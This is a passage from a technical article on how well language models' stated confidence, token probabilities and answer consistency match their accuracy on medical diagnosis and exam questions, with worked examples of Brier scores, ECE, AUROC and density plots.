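The same numbers can explain the oddest result in the table, that GPT-4o's scores were higher when it was wrong. They give a mean of 56.1 for right answers and 65.2 for wrong ones, almost exactly what the study found. More images lacked a fracture than had one, so a "yes" was wrong more often than a "no", and a "yes" came with a high score. I.e., the difference can arise without any self-assessment at all, good or bad. (The numbers were chosen to fit, so they show only that this explanation is possible.)

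A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by asking either for "the probability that your answer is correct" or for "the probability of a fracture", and by checking the output for scores below 50. With two labels, a score below 50 for the chosen label suggests that the model is giving the probability of a fracture rather than the probability that its answer is correct.

Better wording may not be enough, because stated confidence often does not behave like a probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence score for each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four scores should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, the totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the type of score and on whether the answer came from the model or the user. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in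 LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a stated score reflects the model's commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. If so, a model could score "no fracture" at 90 because it is firmly committed to that answer, and a nurse could not treat the score as a 90% chance that the wrist is not broken.

### Heart tracings scored at 95

Newer models can produce a similar spike. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 on 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. All came from patients sent for urgent imaging of the heart's arteries, which found an acute blockage in 24 of them. The researchers asked each model whether the tracing met the criteria for an acute blockage and how confident it was in that diagnosis, from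 0 to 100%. They repeated this five times for every ECG, in separate chats, which gave 180 answers per model.

Gemini's median confidence was 95 both when it was right and when it was wrong, with means of 93.9 and 92.7 respectively. By majority vote over the five runs, it was right on 55.6% of the ECGs. ChatGPT was right on 66.7%, with a mean confidence of 75.1 on right answers and 72.7 on wrong ones.

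Both differences in confidence were statistically significant (p = 0.038 for Gemini and 0.002 for ChatGPT), but at 1.2 and 2.4 points they are too small to be of use to a doctor. The true p-values are probably larger, because the test treats answers as independent and five runs on the same tracing are not.

The Brier scores were 0.400 for Gemini and 0.230 for ChatGPT. Akar and colleagues compare these with 0.25, which they describe as the score for random guessing. More exactly, 0.25 is the score for always saying 0.5. Someone who guesses at random and claims certainty every time gets 0.5. Gemini's result is easy to reconstruct: a model that always says 0.93 and is right 55% of the time has a Brier score of

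0.55 × (0.93 − 1)² + 0.45 × (0.93 − 0)² = 0.003 + 0.389 = 0.392

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the wrong answers, each of which is penalized by 0.86. Gemini would have scored much better with the same diagnoses if its confidence had been 0.5 for every answer.

ChatGPT's 0.230 is better than that, but its varying confidence scores did slightly worse than a well-chosen constant would have, since a model that is right two thirds of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.67 gets 0.222. ChatGPT did better than Gemini because it was right more often and gave lower confidence scores, and hardly at all because its scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

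The study also gives an AUROC for detecting blockages, 0.812 for ChatGPT and 0.615 for Gemini, but these results shouldn't be credited to the stated confidence. The researchers converted each answer to a blockage score, as in the wrist study, and then averaged the five runs. If Gemini answered "yes" at 95 four times and "no" at 95 once, the average would be (4 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.77. The averaged scores would therefore be well spread out even if every stated score were 95, and all of that spread would come from disagreement between the runs, so it would measure answer consistency.

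### How a density plot works

Researchers often show a confidence distribution as a density plot, which is a smoothed histogram. The plotting software puts a small bell-shaped bump on each score, adds up the bumps, and scales the total so that the area under the curve is 1. The share of answers between two scores is the area under the curve between them.

The area under the curve between two scores is the share of answers in that range, and the total area is 1. The height is not a share and depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores lie evenly between 0.90 and 0.95, they occupy a width of 0.05, so the curve must be about 1 / 0.05 = 20 high. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same scores occupy a width of 5 and the curve is 0.2 high. The peak density, the height at the most common score, can therefore be compared between two plots only if they use the same scale.

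They must also use the same smoothing. The smoothing width is the standard deviation of each bump, and when all the scores are identical, the peak density depends only on this width. It is about 0.4 divided by the width, so a width of 0.05 gives a peak of 8, 0.02 gives 20, and 0.01 gives 40.

Most software sets the width automatically. One common rule divides the standard deviation of the scores by the fifth root of the number of answers. Assuming the 14 exceptions all scored 95, this rule gives Gemini's wrist scores a width of about 0.0008 and a peak density of about 480. A larger study produces a taller peak even when the model behaves the same way. With the same proportions of scores but only 200 images, the peak would be about 300.

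A density plot can also mislead when a model gives its confidence in a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and give a confidence score for each. The model used eight different scores and gave exactly 95 for more than half of the sentences. On a scale from 0 to 9, it used seven scores, mostly 8 and 9. A density plot with a small smoothing width shows such scores as a row of separate spikes. A larger width merges them into a smooth hill, which suggests that the model often gave scores of 92 or 93 when it never did. Plotting a separate bar for each score avoids implying scores that the model never gave.

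The last distortion is at the top of the scale, where the bumps can extend past 1 even though confidence can't. With a smoothing width of 0.05, a bump centred on 0.95 has 16% of its area above 1, and a bump centred on 1 has half. Some programs draw the curve past 1. Others cut it off there, which leaves too little area under the remaining curve, or fold the excess back, which doubles the height at exactly 1. Overconfident models give most of their scores near 1, so the plot is least reliable in the range that matters most for judging them.

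For stated confidence, a better measure of spread is the effective number of scores used in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). If p is the share of answers with a given score, then

effective number of scores = exp( − sum over all scores of p × ln p )

A model that uses eight different scores equally often gets a value of 8, while a model that gives one score nearly every time gets little more than 1, even if it occasionally uses the other seven. Gemini's value on the wrist X-rays is about 1.04. The measure needs no smoothing and is the same whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

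### Broad distributions, tall peaks and overconfidence

Even in a trustworthy plot, it is hard to treat both a broad distribution and a tall peak as signs of overconfidence. The area under the distribution is always 1, so a broader distribution generally has a lower peak. If both signs were valid, almost any model would show one of them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026), a study of animal sounds such as dog barks, interprets spread in the opposite way, taking a wide spread within a class as a sign that the model is unsure which class is right. This is a reasonable way to decide, for example, where to collect more recordings. But the study plots only the sounds that the model classified correctly, so its plots couldn't reveal overconfidence.

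The real difficulty is that the distribution gives the number of answers at each score and leaves out how many of them were right. Take the 200 patient notes from the worked example, and suppose that a second hospital runs the same model on 200 notes of its own and happens to get exactly the same scores:

| Stated confidence | Answers at each hospital | Right at first hospital | Right at second hospital |
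|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 54 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 152 | 179 |

The two confidence distributions are identical, so any plot of them has the same spread and peak. But the model is overconfident by 13.5 points at the first hospital and perfectly calibrated at the second.

Something close to this happens with real models. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets, covering triage, diagnosis, safety checks and readings such as blood pressure. The models had to answer at once, without written reasoning, and the confidence score was the probability of the chosen answer, normalised over the allowed answers. Eleven were language models. The rest were versions of Jev, which scores a list of candidate answers instead of writing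 text, and models built along similar lines. Four of the 23 make two instructive pairs:

| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Mean when right | Mean when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.959 | 0.098 | 0.579 | 0.977 | 0.934 |
| AnyJev | 0.961 | 0.099 | 0.478 | 0.967 | 0.956 |
| D3-27B | 0.757 | 0.199 | 0.665 | 0.809 | 0.655 |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 0.724 | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.752 | 0.711 |

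Gemma 4 12B and AnyJev both packed their scores near 1, with almost the same mean and standard deviation, yet Gemma was right 10 percentage points more often. The second pair is more striking. D3-27B and GLiNER2.5-Decide both had broad distributions centred near 0.75, but D3-27B was right about twice as often. It was overconfident by about 9 points and GLiNER2.5-Decide by about 40. (These gaps are approximate, because the accuracies give each dataset equal weight and the mean confidences give each case equal weight.)

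A narrow spike in confidence scores can still accompany greater overconfidence in a particular comparison. Gemma 4 31B had the narrowest distribution of all, with a mean confidence of 0.990 and a standard deviation of 0.052, and its accuracy of 66.3% was almost the same as D3-27B's. Gemma was much more overconfident than D3-27B, but we can only tell this by also looking at their accuracies.

### When a spike is a warning

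If a model gives every answer the same score c, its ECE is |c − accuracy|. With a spike at 0.90, a model is perfectly calibrated if 90% of its answers are right, underconfident if 97% are, and badly overconfident if about half are, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Calibration depends on where the spike is and how accurate the model is, not on how tall the spike is, so a tall peak indicates overconfidence only when accuracy is lower than the score at the peak.

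Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, describe a medical case in which the confidence score stayed nearly constant while accuracy changed. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, the hospital records of 300 patients and asked whether each would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The simplest of their four prompts contained only the patient's data. The others added four solved examples, the five features that had most influenced a conventional model's prediction for that patient, or both.

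| Added to the patient's data | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.856 | 0.490 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Five features | 0.856 | 0.520 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Four examples | 0.937 | 0.683 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.186 | 0.202 |

The paper's abstract describes the confidence as "near-constant (0.856–0.937)". The two figures are averages for different prompts, not the range across patients. Scores varied very little within each prompt, and the differences between prompts came from whether they included solved examples.

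In the first three rows, the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, as it does for a spike. In the last row, the ECE is larger than that difference, so the scores must have varied enough for some bins to be underconfident while others were overconfident.

Overconfidence fell when the examples were added, because accuracy rose by much more than confidence did. Since the scores moved closer to 1, someone looking only at their distribution might have concluded that overconfidence was getting worse.

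Dasula and colleagues also divided the 300 patients into three groups by the conventional model's confidence. With the four examples in the prompt, Qwen's mean confidence in the three groups was 0.934, 0.935 and 0.943, and its accuracy was 54%, 74% and 65%. The 54% is uncertain because the first group had only 35 patients, but there is no sign that Qwen's confidence followed its accuracy across the groups. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by Qwen's confidence was 0.533. Because Qwen's score barely varied, the correction the researchers then fitted used other information about each patient.

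### Spread and discrimination

Discrimination requires some spread in the confidence scores, but sometimes only a little. For the invented Model D in the first section, a difference of 0.04 between the scores for right and wrong answers was enough.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are informative either. GPT-4o's wrist scores were widely spread, but they followed the label. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on four non-medical classification tasks and, as a baseline, gave each answer a random confidence score between 0 and 1. These scores were spread across the whole range, but their AUROC was 0.482, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Their ECE was 0.223, slightly better than the 0.235 for the model's own stated confidence, partly because random scores average 0.5 and can't be overconfident to the same degree.

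The same researchers found a way to increase the spread without changing the answers. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other digits in each position. They averaged over those digits, so a model that nearly wrote "85" gets a score a little below 95. This raised the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630 on the film reviews, and the number reached 2,227 on product searches. Averaged over the four tasks, the ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234 and the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer scores are useful because they give users many more thresholds to choose from, but they are about as overconfident as before.

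Du and colleagues broadened the scores differently, by asking about each candidate answer in a separate yes/no question and then normalising the "yes" probabilities to add up to 1. D3-27B's mean confidence fell from 0.757 to 0.654, and its probabilities were less concentrated on one answer. But its scores became less useful. For every share of the most confident answers that the researchers tried keeping, fewer were right than before. For Jev, the same change made the most confident answers more accurate.

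*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes CalibSFT, a training method that teaches models to use the whole confidence scale. For one model tested on unfamiliar questions, the effective number of scores rose from 7 to 73, and calibration improved too. This counts against the idea that a broad spread of scores is a symptom of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the broader spread caused the improvement. Training a model to match its scores to its accuracy will usually spread the scores out, because some questions are harder than others, but so would adding random noise.

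In the wrist study, the wide spread of the image classifier's fracture probabilities helped distinguish fractures from normal wrists. Most fractures were in the upper part of the range, and most normal wrists were in the lower part. The AUROC was 0.905, and the predicted probabilities broadly agreed with how often fractures occurred.

### Plotting right and wrong answers separately

Once someone has established which answers were right, plotting separate confidence curves for right and wrong answers takes little extra effort and is far more informative. The scores discriminate between right and wrong answers if the curve for right answers sits at clearly higher confidence, but not if the two curves coincide. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy then shows whether the model is overconfident on average.

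The two curves contain what a single curve lacks. Let a be the model's overall accuracy, and let r(c) and w(c) be the heights of the two curves at score c, each drawn with an area of 1. Then

accuracy at score c = a × r(c) / (a × r(c) + (1 − a) × w(c))

The fraction's denominator is the height of the combined curve, which does not determine the fraction on its own. At the first hospital, 80 of the 152 right answers (0.526) and 20 of the 48 wrong ones (0.417) had a score of 0.95. The formula gives 0.76 × 0.526 / (0.76 × 0.526 + 0.24 × 0.417) = 0.80, which matches the 80 right answers out of 100 in the table.

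*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, 2023) includes density plots of both kinds for nine models of that time. Each model answered 40 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and law-school admission tests, and rated itself from 1 to 10 before and after each answer. The researchers asked "How well do you think you did?", so the ratings aren't strictly probabilities, and 40 questions per model is a small sample. The results are now historical, but they illustrate three quite different cases.

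GPT-4's confidence ratings before answering were narrowly distributed, with a mean of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 0.57. It rated its confidence above 7 on all 40 questions but got 15 wrong. A plot of its ratings alone would look like that of a model whose high confidence was justified.

Claude 2's ratings had the broadest distribution, with a standard deviation of 4.2 after answering. It got 14 of the 18 answers it rated above 7 right, and none of the 14 it rated below 5. Much of this came from one type of question, since it gave 0 to all ten admission-test questions and got all ten wrong, but those low ratings were still useful. Llama 2 13B's ratings were also fairly spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.9, but they were of little help, since only 8 of the 33 answers it rated above 7 were right. Both distributions were broader than GPT-4's, but their breadth doesn't show that Claude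 2's high ratings were worth trusting and Llama 2 13B's were not.

If the curves for right and wrong answers each have an area of 1, GPT-4's 15 wrong answers take up as much room as its 25 right ones, and a reader can't see the error rate. Scaling each curve by its number of answers fixes this. With two labels, it also helps to split the answers by label, which makes four curves. Otherwise, GPT-4o's wrist scores would seem to show that the model is more confident when it is wrong. The more likely explanation is that "yes" answers had high scores and made up more of the errors.

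Comparing mean confidence with accuracy requires fewer labelled cases than the curves do. With 100 independent cases, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 10 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's on the ECGs, where confidence averaged about 93 and a little over half the diagnoses were right. ChatGPT 5.2's gap of roughly 8 points could go undetected.

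## Medical exam questions: stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Medical exams come with answer keys, so researchers can check a model's confidence scores on thousands of questions without asking doctors to label cases. Three studies published in 2025 did this, mostly with models from 2024. All three collected the models' stated confidence, and one also recorded the token probability of the same answers.

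### Confidence on right and wrong answers

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965. Two physicians checked a sample of the reworded questions and found no change in clinical meaning. The prompt asked for an answer and told the model to divide 100% among the four options.

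Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. Seven of the models show the range (all figures are percentages, except the difference, which is in percentage points):

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Mean when right | Mean when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
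| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | +18.1 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 | 58.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | +33.3 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | +29.5 | 74.4 | 76.4 |

The weakest models were highly overconfident, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were somewhat underconfident. Qwen2 72B's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but its scores were only about 2 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so they would be of little use for finding its mistakes.

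Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest confidence gap between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, but their own table shows a gap of 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. Neither gap is much help in telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

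### The same models with a different prompt

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models on the 300 multiple-choice questions of a 2022 self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists, and asked for confidence from 0 to 10. It measured the AUROC directly, which was 0.604 for GPT-4o and highest, at 0.626, for o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

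Every model was overconfident. Accuracy ranged from about 30% to 82%, but mean confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6 out of 10. The most accurate model, o1-preview, also had the lowest ECE (0.100) and the lowest Brier score (0.157). Its accuracy explains the low Brier score, because assigning every answer a confidence of 81.6%, equal to the model's accuracy, would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.816 × 0.184 = 0.150.

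GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right on 74% of the questions in both studies, which makes it easy to compare their confidence:

| Model | Confidence minus accuracy, Omar and colleagues | Confidence minus accuracy, Naderi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −11 points | +15 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4 points | +12 points |

The questions were different, but the prompts seem the more likely cause. A model that has to divide 100% among four options will usually give some to the alternatives, which lowers the score of its chosen answer. A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't have this effect. Naderi and colleagues also told the models to answer as experts because this raised accuracy, but they suspect it also encouraged overconfidence. So it makes little sense to call GPT-4o "underconfident" or "overconfident" on medical questions without giving the prompt, although its discrimination was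 poor in both cases.

### Two confidence scores for one answer

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) examines whether token probabilities identify errors better than stated confidence does. In 2024 the researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, at temperature 0. The prompt required a single line containing the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the unnormalised probability of the letter.

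Stated confidence clustered between 90 and 100, usually in multiples of 5. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more, and for all nine models they were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table shows five of these models. The threshold is the token probability, rounded to a whole percentage, that best separated right from wrong answers.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Threshold for token probability | Accuracy above it | Accuracy below it |
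|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |

For GPT-4o, these results imply that about 28% of the answers fell below the token probability threshold and that they included 87% of its errors. With the best threshold for stated confidence, a reviewer would have had to check about 38% of the answers to find 74% of the errors. (The researchers chose both thresholds on the same questions they used to evaluate them, so both results are somewhat flattering.)

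Token probabilities had a smaller advantage over stated confidence where a model answered fewer questions correctly. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, their AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

It was less clear that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence. Their Brier scores were lower for every model, but the Brier score also depends on discrimination. Stated confidence sometimes did better for the larger models on a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers per bin. Both kinds of confidence score were generally too high.

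### How a score can rank answers well and still be too high

Scores that are all close to 1 can still discriminate well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a token probability of 0.9999 and gets 57 of them right, and gives another 40 answers 0.98 and gets 22 right. Its mean confidence is 0.992 and its accuracy is 0.79, so it is overconfident by 20 points. But its AUROC is 0.79, because 18 of the 21 errors are in the lower-scoring group.

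Rounding both scores to the nearest 5% gives every answer 100%, which lowers the AUROC to 0.5 but only raises the ECE from 0.20 to 0.21. Stated confidence often has this problem because models mostly write round numbers. GPT-4's best threshold in the table rounds to 100%, so the useful differences between its token probabilities were smaller than one percentage point.

More recent models are also overconfident, though their confidence scores still rank answers well. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models from 2025 on 1,552 questions from Spain's residency exam, using normalised token probabilities as confidence scores. Gemma 3 27B had a mean confidence of about 0.99 but was right 76% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.80, and the 10% of its answers with the lowest confidence were right only 39% of the time. Across the four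 models, the ECE ranged from 0.21 to 0.29.

MedGemma 27B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, gave lower confidence scores and had a slightly lower ECE. Its AUROC was practically unchanged and its accuracy was 2 points lower. Lowering all the scores made the model less overconfident but no better at identifying its errors.

Rounding doesn't fully explain why stated confidence discriminates poorly. Kumaran compared the two scores on general multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B answered without written reasoning. AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated on a 0–100 scale. Adding stated confidence to token probability barely improved predictions of whether an answer was right. When Kumaran later asked each model whether to give its answer to a user or reply "I don't know", stated confidence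 predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness.

The comparison depends on what text precedes the answer when researchers read its token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on general questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing the text before it. After the prompt that had produced the answer, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the bare question, token probabilities for the same answers had an AUROC of only 0.568. Bentegeac and colleagues read the probability in the response that produced the answer, so their result avoids this problem. But a hospital that computes token probabilities afterwards, with a shorter prompt, may not get the same benefit.

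### Hidden token probabilities and written reasoning

If a provider hides token probabilities, users lose the measure that better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-4o on the US exam questions, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues excluded Claude and Gemini because neither offered token probabilities at the time.

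Access to token probabilities has not improved much since. Anthropic still does not return them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, requesting them causes an error on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.2, like GPT-6 Sol, returns them only when reasoning is turned off.

Even on an open model, the probability of the final letter is less informative after written reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, found that as the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, token probabilities lost their advantage over stated confidence, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of seven comparisons.

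One remedy is to use the probabilities of the whole reasoning text. When a model's answer is wrong, tokens at several reasoning steps may have low probabilities even if the final letter's probability is close to 1. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that this kind of score had a lower ECE than one based on the answer alone for every model and dataset, though some of the intervals overlapped. The score requires the probability of every reasoning token, so users can't compute it for models that don't provide them.

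Reasoning may improve stated confidence, which would offset some of the loss. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated than similar models without reasoning, and attributed this to their adjusting their confidence as they work through a problem. The gastroenterology results only partly support this. The reasoning model o1-preview had the lowest ECE and was right more often than GPT-4o, but its AUROC was 0.576, lower than GPT-4o's, so its confidence scores were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

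### Models from 2025

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and five models from 2025 on 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained and gave its answer. A second prompt showed it that answer and asked it to "rate the uncertainty" from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). The wording is awkward because a higher score means less uncertainty, and the prompt doesn't ask for a probability.

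The last column below gives the ECE each model would have had if its stated confidence had always been 100%. This ECE equals the model's error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if every score were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
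| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

These errors are much smaller than GPT-3.5's 33 points, partly because the models are more accurate. A model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident, and its ECE was almost as high as if it had claimed certainty on every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was about half what it would have been if it had always claimed certainty.

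Boie and colleagues do not report whether the other models were overconfident or underconfident overall, but ECE limits the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. GPT-5's mean confidence must have been within about 6 points of its accuracy, so between 85% and 97%. The models were systematically overconfident in social and preventive medicine, the specialty with the worst calibration, where the average ECE was 0.141, compared with 0.041 for skin diseases.

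Small differences in ECE in the table mean little. The researchers calculated ECE separately for each specialty and averaged the results, and with only 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.02 or more by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differ by only 0.003. The researchers also didn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether these models' stated confidence separates right from wrong answers any better than GPT-4o's did.

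### From exam questions to patients

The models behind all of these results may have seen the questions in training, which would make them accurate and confident on the exam but less accurate on new patients. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues could test this because the latest of their Spanish exams took place in January 2026, after the release of all four models. The models were 1 to 5 points more accurate on it than on the older exams, with almost the same mean confidence and a slightly lower ECE. The AUROCs were also higher, between 0.81 and 0.87. This is good evidence that memorised answers didn't produce the earlier results, although it comes from a single exam, which had 194 scored questions and may have been easier than the others.

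A model can also rely on familiar patterns without having seen the exact question. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 new questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who has no brain and takes blood thinners, which normally raise the suspicion of a brain bleed. GPT-4o still treated a bleed as possible.

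Five physicians got an average of 66% of these questions right, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%. Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how consistent its answers were over 15 runs. By this measure, the leading models of early 2025 were overconfident, and their Brier scores were worse than on a standard set of clinical questions. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to mislead, so the error rate is little guide to how models would perform on ordinary patients. But the result shows that models that are well calibrated on familiar questions can be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones.

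The other part of the objection is that an exam question has only one right answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, points out that open-ended clinical answers can be partly correct, which makes confidence harder to calibrate. If the true diagnosis is bacterial pneumonia and the model answers "pneumonia", someone has to decide whether that counts as correct before calculating an ECE. This matters less for classification, where the model also chooses from a short list of labels. However, doctors can disagree about a patient's correct label, and there is no exam board to remove the doubtful cases as there is for exam questions.

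Exam questions are also unusually complete. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* notes that exam scores reveal little about calibration on incomplete or contradictory patient data. On 171 questions from the Spanish exam that came with a clinical image, Gemma 3 27B was right 68% of the time with the image and 70% without it. The text usually contained enough information to find the answer, but a hurried intake note may not.

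Difficulty is probably the most serious problem in applying exam results to patients. Naderi and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, using the share of human test-takers who had answered each one correctly. In the six models they examined this way, accuracy fell on the harder questions while stated confidence stayed almost the same. Overconfidence therefore increases with difficulty, and a clinic whose cases are harder than the exam questions should expect more of it.

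## Diagnosis by 2025 and 2026 models: repeated answers and conflicting measures

Most of the exam studies relied on a confidence score that came with a single answer. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model 20 times to compare stated confidence with answer consistency. They used 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had five possible answers, one to five images, and a brief note of the patient's age, sex and complaint or history.

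GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from the second half of 2025, reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o, from 2024, did not. Gemini's most common answer over the 20 runs was right on 72% of the cases, compared with 68% for GPT-5, 55% for Claude and 47% for GPT-4o. The website's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

### Three ways to score 20 answers

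Suppose a model answers A 12 times, B 5 times and C 3 times. The simplest score is answer consistency (the majority share), which is 12/20 = 0.60. It doesn't depend on how the other eight answers were distributed, so it would still be 0.60 if all eight had been B.

The second score, R_H, takes the other answers into account. It starts from the entropy H, which is 0 when all runs agree and grows as the answers scatter:

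H = − sum over all options of p × log₂ p

R_H = 1 − H / log₂ k

Here p is the share of runs that chose a given option and k is the number of options. For shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, H is 0.442 + 0.500 + 0.411 = 1.353. With five options, log₂ k is 2.322, so R_H = 1 − 1.353/2.322 = 0.42. If the other eight answers had all been B, R_H would be 0.58.

R_H runs from 0 to 1, but it is not defined as the probability of being right. It also depends on the number of options in the question. A 12 to 8 split between two answers gives an R_H of 0.03 if the question has two options, 0.58 if it has five and 0.71 if it has ten.

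The third score also uses the confidence the model stated in each run. Han and colleagues multiply each option's share of the runs by the mean stated confidence of the runs that chose it, and call the highest result the Top Weighted Score. Suppose the mean stated confidence was 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.70 for C:

A: 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51

B: 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225

C: 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105

The answer is A, with a Top Weighted Score of 0.51. The highest weighted score can also go to an answer that only a minority of runs chose. If 11 runs chose A with a mean confidence of 0.70 and 9 chose B with a mean confidence of 0.90, B would win by 0.405 to 0.385.

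### What the extra runs bought

The table gives the results for the three newer models, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Stated" is the confidence from the first run, judged against that run's answer.

| Model and score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, stated | 0.532 (0.439–0.625) | 0.208 (0.120–0.298) | 0.229 (0.152–0.313) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, majority share | 0.790 (0.682–0.897) | 0.168 (0.109–0.264) | 0.178 (0.117–0.244) |
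| Gemini 3 Pro, R_H | 0.779 (0.672–0.887) | 0.119 (0.078–0.210) | 0.164 (0.109–0.226) |
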